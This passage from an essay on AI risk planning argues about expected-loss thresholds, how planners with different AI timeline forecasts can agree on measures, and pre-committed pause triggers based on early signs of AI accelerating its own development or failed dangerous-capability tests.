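The rule fails more seriously when the possible loss is enormous. If being unprepared would mean a loss of a million units, preparing is worthwhile at a chance of one in a million, and nobody can estimate such small chances for AI. A planner who followed the rule would have to pay for protection against every imaginable catastrophe and would run out of money. The rule also treats *p* as fixed, even though a plan can change it. Anthropic tries to make AI safer by leading the industry, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If such preparation raises the chance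 of a turning point from 10% to 15% and prevents a quarter of the loss, the average loss rises from 2 units (10% of 20) to 2.25 (15% of 15), before counting the cost of preparing.

### Planning without agreement on the stage

People with very different forecasts can often agree on a plan, because their estimates only need to fall on the same side of the probability at which the plan becomes worthwhile. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected high-level machine intelligence much later than Eli Lifland, in August 2026, expected an Automated Coder, but both gave their milestone a 10% chance of arriving by some time in 2027. By either forecast, a measure that is worthwhile at a 5% chance is worth taking, and one that needs a 24% chance isn't yet. Disagreement about AI's stage matters most for costly measures that can't be undone.

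Planners can also choose in advance what evidence will make them act. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed that companies start measuring early signs of AI speeding up its own development, and pause if they see them before the right protections are in place. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had suggested a similar scheme in which companies pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Such a plan gives someone who expects AGI next year the protection they want, and someone who expects it in 2050 gives up little by agreeing, since they expect the pause to be decades away.

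Such plans depend on measurements arriving in time, and Anthropic has admitted that it recognised an acceleration only after it happened. They also need enough time between the signal and the danger. If the pace of AI progress doubled with each generation, a company might have only weeks to respond. Measures that take long to set up, such as laws, secure data centres and a supply of trained evaluators, therefore have to begin before the warning, although a 14-day wait can begin the day a model finishes training.
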